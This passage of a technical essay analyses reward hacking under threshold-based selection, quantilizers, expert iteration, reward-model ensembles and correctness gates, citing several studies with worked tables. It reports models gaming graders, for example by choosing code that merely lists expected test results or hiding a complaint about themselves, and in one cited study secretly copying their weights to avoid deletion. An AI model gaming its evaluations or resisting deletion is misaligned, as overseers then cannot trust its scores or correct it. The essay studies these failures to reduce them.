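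The comparison doesn't show whether thresholds make exploits more or less common. In RE-Bench, agents try to get the highest score they can, so its high exploit rate comes from tasks without a flat reward. The gap between visible and hidden test results in *SpecBench* is more direct evidence about pass-or-fail tests.

A small replication suggests that the rate of exploits depends heavily on the prompt. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant gave o3 a RE-Bench task about speeding up model training. A language model judged all ten runs to be exploits, even when the instructions stated that o3 must train the model and not copy a reference one. After the participant added a line saying that any attempt at cheating would mean disqualification, the number fell to three out of ten. Ten runs is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce so large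 a difference. The warning made exploits less likely without changing the scoring, which is the same as improving π.

### Using accepted outputs as training data

Developers can also train without reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They sample outputs, keep those that reach the threshold, fine-tune the model to imitate them, and repeat. The method is called expert iteration when the fine-tuned model generates the next round's outputs.

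*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, 2024) tested whether exploits learned this way carry over to new tasks. The experiment trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and gave it space to reason before answering. Each answer scored 0 or 1, and the four training datasets rewarded behavior such as agreeing with a person's false belief. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every prompt five times and was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers to 100 prompts from each dataset, one answer per prompt.

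The exploit rate on four other datasets rose to 2.6 times its original level. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, on a task where the model could choose code that merely listed the expected test results. After training, the model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how its answer would be graded, which may be how exploitation spread to these datasets.

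In further experiments, training the model to imitate exploits written by GPT-4, or showing it those exploits as examples in the prompt, raised its exploitation rate on held-out datasets to between 1.3 and 2.0 times that of the best comparison model.

On every expert-iteration prompt, only an exploit could score 1, so the acceptable set contained no honest answers. The experiment therefore measures how far exploits spread once a threshold has accepted them, not how often a threshold would accept them when honest answers can also pass. The tasks were also all multiple-choice, with both options written out, so the model didn't have to discover an exploit itself.

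Exploits can quickly become the most common answers to such prompts. If the model exploits a prompt with probability e, at least one of five answers is an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − e)^5. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected answers exactly, an initial exploit rate of 5% would become 23% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. Real fine-tuning is less exact, but selection still favors exploits in every round.

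Training on exploits that look harmless can also lead to harmful behavior in other settings. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* used 1,073 dialogues in which a user sets a task and states how the answer will be graded, for example by whether it uses polite phrases. The answers satisfy the stated measure but are otherwise poor. The researchers filtered out anything harmful, then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1, on the rest. Some of the models' later answers discussed subjugating humanity, and in others a model tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying its own weights. Here too, every training example was an exploit by design. A dataset filtered by a threshold would normally contain sound answers as well, which might weaken the effect.

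How developers generate the candidate outputs matters as much as how they filter them. *Honesty to Subterfuge* studied models that try a task, reflect on the result and try again within one conversation. These models found exploits that never appeared in 10,000 independent attempts. If training data is produced this way, the reference distribution is the distribution of outputs from the whole process, including retries. An exploit that occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 single attempts may be common under that process, and a limit calculated from single attempts would then be far too optimistic.

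### When each round becomes the next reference

The quantilizer's cap of 1/q gives less protection if each trained model becomes the reference for the next round. Let P₁ be the distribution after one round and P₂ after two. Then P₁(y) ≤ π(y)/q, and the second round applies the same limit relative to P₁, so

P₂(y) ≤ P₁(y)/q ≤ π(y)/q².

After k rounds (k here is the number of rounds, not the average hidden cost), the probability of y is at most π(y)(1/q)^k. With q = 10%, five rounds can make an output 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start. An exploit that π produced once in a million draws could then appear in 10% of outputs, even though no single round multiplied its probability by more than 10.

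If the ranking never changes, keeping the top half twice is the same as keeping the top quarter once. The table shows what happens when developers keep the top half in every round of the earlier example, where true reward equals the quantile up to 0.95 and the top 5% of outputs are worthless exploits. The figures are for the idealized case in which each fine-tuned model reproduces the accepted outputs exactly.

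| Rounds | Share of original outputs still possible | Limit on the ratio to π | Exploit share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 20% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 40% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 16 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 100% | 0 |

Two rounds of training help, but after five, only exploits remain. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so developers who watched only that would think the model was steadily improving.

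If the minimum score τ is fixed, every output already reaches it after the first round, so later rounds accept everything and change nothing. The exploit share stays at 10% and the average true reward at 0.65. Compounding happens only if developers raise the minimum, and keeping the top fraction of each new model's outputs raises it automatically.

In practice, even a fixed minimum allows some drift, because each round keeps a finite sample. If developers keep N outputs for a prompt and train the model to reproduce that sample exactly, the chance that two of its answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N per round, on average. With N = 10, it halves in about seven rounds. The acceptable answer that survives could be an exploit, and the more common an exploit is, the more likely it is to survive.

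Resetting the reference of a KL penalty has a similar effect. If each round uses a penalty of strength λ relative to the previous round's model, every round multiplies the odds by another factor of e^(r/λ). This means k rounds give the same result as one round at λ/k, so ten rounds at λ = 1 amount to one round at 0.1. This steadily favors the highest-scoring exploits when the reward is an ordinary score, but a reward of 0 or 1 makes acceptable outputs more common while keeping their relative proportions the same as under π.

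Developers can prevent the compounding by measuring every round against the original model. Because language models assign a probability to any text, developers can compute P(y)/π(y) for a sample of the latest model's outputs and look for very large ratios. They can also multiply together the fractions accepted in successive rounds. If the product falls to one in 10,000 after ten rounds of mild selection, those rounds together permit as much amplification as a single quantilizer with q = 0.01%.

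## Adding a second signal that separates exploits from good outputs

If an exploit and a good answer both score 8, a rule based on the score alone treats them alike. The reference-weighted rule can favor the good answer if π produces it more often, so π already serves as a second signal. Developers can add others, such as another reward model, a measure of how unfamiliar an output is, or a score for a different quality. An added signal lowers the exploit share only if, among outputs that reach the first threshold, it rejects a larger fraction of exploits than of good outputs.

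### Two thresholds

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are exploits, and a threshold on one reward model accepts 90% of good outputs and 50% of exploits. Developers add a second reward model with the same acceptance rates and require every output to pass both. If the two models err independently, exploits pass both with probability 0.5² = 0.25 and good outputs with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The exploit share of accepted outputs is then 0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.81), or about 3.3%.

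| Thresholds | Exploits accepted | Good outputs accepted | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Two, independent errors | 25% | 81% | 3.3% |
| Two, fully correlated errors | 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Two, errors shared on exploits but independent on good outputs | 50% | 81% | 6.4% |

If the two models' errors are fully correlated, adding the second model changes nothing. In the last row, adding it makes the results slightly worse because it rejects more good outputs but no more exploits. This could happen if both models score long lists highly but their scores for ordinary answers differ at random.

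Measured correlations between AI judges lie between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If the same correlation held separately among exploits and among good outputs in the example above, the second threshold would lower the exploit share to about 4.4%.

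Requiring every judge to agree did not remove the shared errors. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong on the same item. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two cautious ways to combine reward models. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score any model gives an output. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another answer 0, 3 and 6. Both answers average 3, but the first scores 3 and the second scores 0 under worst-case optimization,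 and also under uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 0.5.

Worst-case scoring fits naturally with satisficing because the lowest score reaches τ exactly when every model's score does. Training on comparisons doesn't fix a scale's zero point, so developers have to align the models' scales before applying a shared threshold.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, maximized their combined scores, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, best-of-n with the average score over-optimized, but neither cautious method did, even at n = 12,500. The cautious methods' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent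 it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

The lowest score can be much safer than the average. Suppose two reward models each wrongly add 100 points to one output in 1,000, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent.

| Score used | Accepted only through an error, τ = 3 | Average true reward, τ = 3 | Accepted only through an error, τ = 4 | Average true reward, τ = 4 |
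|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 43% | 1.89 | 97% | 0.13 |
| Average of two | 60% | 1.32 | 98% | 0.07 |
| Lower of two | 0.07% | 3.28 | 3% | 4.10 |

Averaging the two models' scores does worse than using one model, because an error in either model is enough to lift an output over the threshold. Using the lower score fails only when both models err on the same output, which happens once in a million draws. The best threshold then rises from 2.44 to about 4.1, but at 5, errors again account for 78% of accepted outputs.

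Later experiments did not find this large advantage for the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that using the lowest score was generally worse than other ways of combining scores, and that the plain average was usually at or near the top. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The average picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and the lowest score and an uncertainty penalty each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within chance. These results suggest that, unlike in the example, the errors that matter in practice are seldom rare, large and independent.

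Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors by pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds and building reward models from each. Combining reward models with different pretraining worked better than combining ones that differed only in their final training. Summaries selected by best-of-n beat the original model's 90% of the time when the combined reward models had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

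But reinforcement learning against the more diverse group still led to exploits. In one task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so the data had no obvious pattern that would make the reward models score lists higher. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs far from the comparison data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

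No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an argument similar to the one Everitt and colleagues used for corrupt rewards. If the true quality of each output were higher by some amount h(y), and every model's error on that output were lower by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between the models would stay the same, but the shared error would be different. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the models, such as human grades or a test of whether the answer is correct.

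Using models from different developers is not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model against the average judgment of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. The model's accuracy on math problems improved at first, then declined while the average judgment kept rising.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

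Another approach is to distrust scores for outputs unlike those the reward model usually sees. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea to best-of-n. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. On a familiar kind of answer the prediction is close, and on an unusual one it tends to be further off. If α(y) is the squared prediction error, the system picks the answer with the highest value of

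r(y) − λα(y).

Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune change how strongly a system pursues the score, whereas this method changes the score itself.

The researchers trained the predictor on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested it on new problems of that kind, harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

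| What the system maximized | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on familiar problems. On the other two benchmarks, the reward model was so unreliable that the system did better by ignoring its score and choosing the most familiar answer. Selecting by the combined score also led to over-optimization on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as n grew. Subtracting a second signal weakened the incentive to exploit the reward model but did not remove it.

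Some of the improvement may come from answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked first among 1,000 answers a long, wrong calculation about laundry that did not end with the answer in the required form. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues say their method favors familiar formats, which helps when those formats tend to appear with correct answers.

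Making the predictor more accurate did not improve detection. The larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well. Checking for familiarity also doesn't catch flattery or padding, because ordinary models routinely produce both.

### Keeping training within the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues use a similar idea during training in a method called behavior-supported policy optimization. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the data it learned from. A token is "supported" if this prediction gives it a probability above zero. Since a language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, a practical version also needs a small probability threshold.

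During reinforcement learning, the method estimates how much reward will follow each token. It replaces the estimate for any unsupported token with the lowest possible value, however high the reward model would score the finished answer, and leaves estimates for supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every move away from the original model, including moves to text that the reward model can judge well.

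In experiments with proxy reward models of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising under this method, while most of the alternatives over-optimized. Those alternatives included ordinary reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, constrained training and both of the cautious ways of combining reward models that Coste and colleagues tested, here using four models. The method also kept improving the gold reward at KL divergences where the KL penalty had already failed.

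Dai and colleagues prove that training improves steadily until it reaches the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. If the reward model is wrong about familiar text, the method will still find and exploit the error. Such errors could be common, because the proxy often disagreed with the gold model even on fully supported answers. Text can also be strange as a whole even when each token plausibly follows the last, as with repeated stock phrases.

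### Maximizing one reward with minimums on the others

A second signal can also measure a different quality. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) builds on Simon's idea of satisficing to introduce SITAlign, which maximizes one reward while requiring others to reach a minimum. In the paper's test, GPT-4 judged answers with a range of harmlessness scores and rated more than 90% of those above −12 as harmless, so the paper argues that pushing the score higher brings little benefit.

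SITAlign works while a model is writing and requires no further training. At each step, it takes ten likely next tokens and estimates the final rewards that would follow each one. It then chooses a token with probability proportional to

π(token) × exp((Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … )/β),

where Q₁ is the expected main reward, Q₂ and so on are the other expected rewards, and β controls how closely the model stays to π. If an answer is on course to miss a minimum, the corresponding weight λ should rise. If a minimum is easily met, its weight should be zero, and that reward then has no influence. Solving for the exact weights at every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them.

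SITAlign was set to maximize helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a minimum. As judged by GPT-4, its rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the two. The other method did better on harmlessness, so the result shows that developers can gain helpfulness by giving up harmlessness above the minimum they need.

It doesn't show that the minimum prevented exploitation. SITAlign still maximizes the main reward, so it would favor a padded or flattering answer that the helpfulness model overrated, provided the answer was harmless enough. Its minimums also apply to expected values, like the aspirations of Dima and colleagues, so a few very high scores can make up for low ones. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

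### Does a threshold still matter?

A good enough second signal seems to make satisficing unnecessary. If it rejected every exploit, developers could safely maximize the main reward among the remaining outputs and would lose quality by stopping at a threshold. Coste et al. and Dai et al. both got their best results by maximizing.

However, an almost perfect filter may not stop a strong maximizer from selecting exploits. In the earlier example, the top 5% of outputs are worthless exploits. Suppose a second signal rejects a random 99% of these exploits and no good outputs.

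| Rule for choosing among the remaining outputs | Exploit share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 100% | 0 |
| Best-of-100 | 5% | 0.89 |
| Accept everything above the 92nd percentile | 1.6% | 0.92 |

The few exploits that the filter misses still have the highest scores, so a perfect maximizer always picks one. The threshold does well because good outputs now outnumber those exploits. Without the filter, the best threshold gave a true reward of only 0.69. Best-of-100 does nearly as well as the threshold because it seldom draws an exploit that passed the filter. The threshold therefore adds little when the search is modest.

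Real filters may be worse than this at stopping a trained model, because training can push the model toward exploits that pass both signals. In the example with two independent reward models, a quarter of the exploits pass both. If each training run settled permanently on the first acceptable output it found, about one run in 30 would end with an exploit, compared with one in 17 with a single threshold. The second reward model would not correct those runs, because their exploits already pass both thresholds.

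Developers may also have reason to use the second signal as a threshold, which rejects any output that fails it, whatever the main reward. If they instead subtract a penalty from the main reward, an exploit with a high enough main reward can still outrank good answers. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found scored an average of 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, so the penalty would have to exceed 26 points to reverse that order.

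When developers combine a correctness check with a softer score, training can still reward outputs that fail the check. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training in which some programs failed an automatic check because they lacked a required function. If an AI judge gives such a program 0.4 and the judge's score has a weight of 0.5, the program still earns a reward of 0.2. When every attempt fails the check, training reinforces whichever broken program the judge scores highest. The paper recommends counting the judge's score only if the program passes. *VeriGate* (2026) also reports that using a check as a gate worked better than adding its result to another reward with a fixed weight.

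*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model could raise its reward while its answers got worse. This exploitation stopped once rewards for good working habits depended on the correctness of the answer. This gate worked because partly correct answers could also pass it. If only fully correct answers pass and nearly every attempt fails, the gate blocks the other rewards too, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. But partial credit has its own risk. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a pass-or-fail check for physics answers because training against a more detailed score invites exploitation.

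These gates check whether an answer is correct, and such checks are usually harder to exploit than a learned score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared the two when choosing among up to 2,048 programs. With a learned verifier, the gold reward peaked at around 512 programs and then fell to 0.104, while with a check that ran the programs, it kept rising and reached 0.831. Running only a few programs can also help. When the researchers ran the verifier's 32 highest-scoring programs in each of ten rounds and retrained it on the results, the gold reward of its choices rose from 0.154 to 0.306. Without retraining, it fell to 0.125.

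None of these experiments directly compares satisficing with adding a second signal. Dai and colleagues come closest, because they tested constrained training, reward-model combinations and their own method on the same task. But constrained training controls only the average proxy reward, so it doesn't test satisficing. A direct test would compare maximizing the proxy reward with choosing randomly among outputs above a threshold, each with and without the second signal, using the same reward model and the same amount of search.
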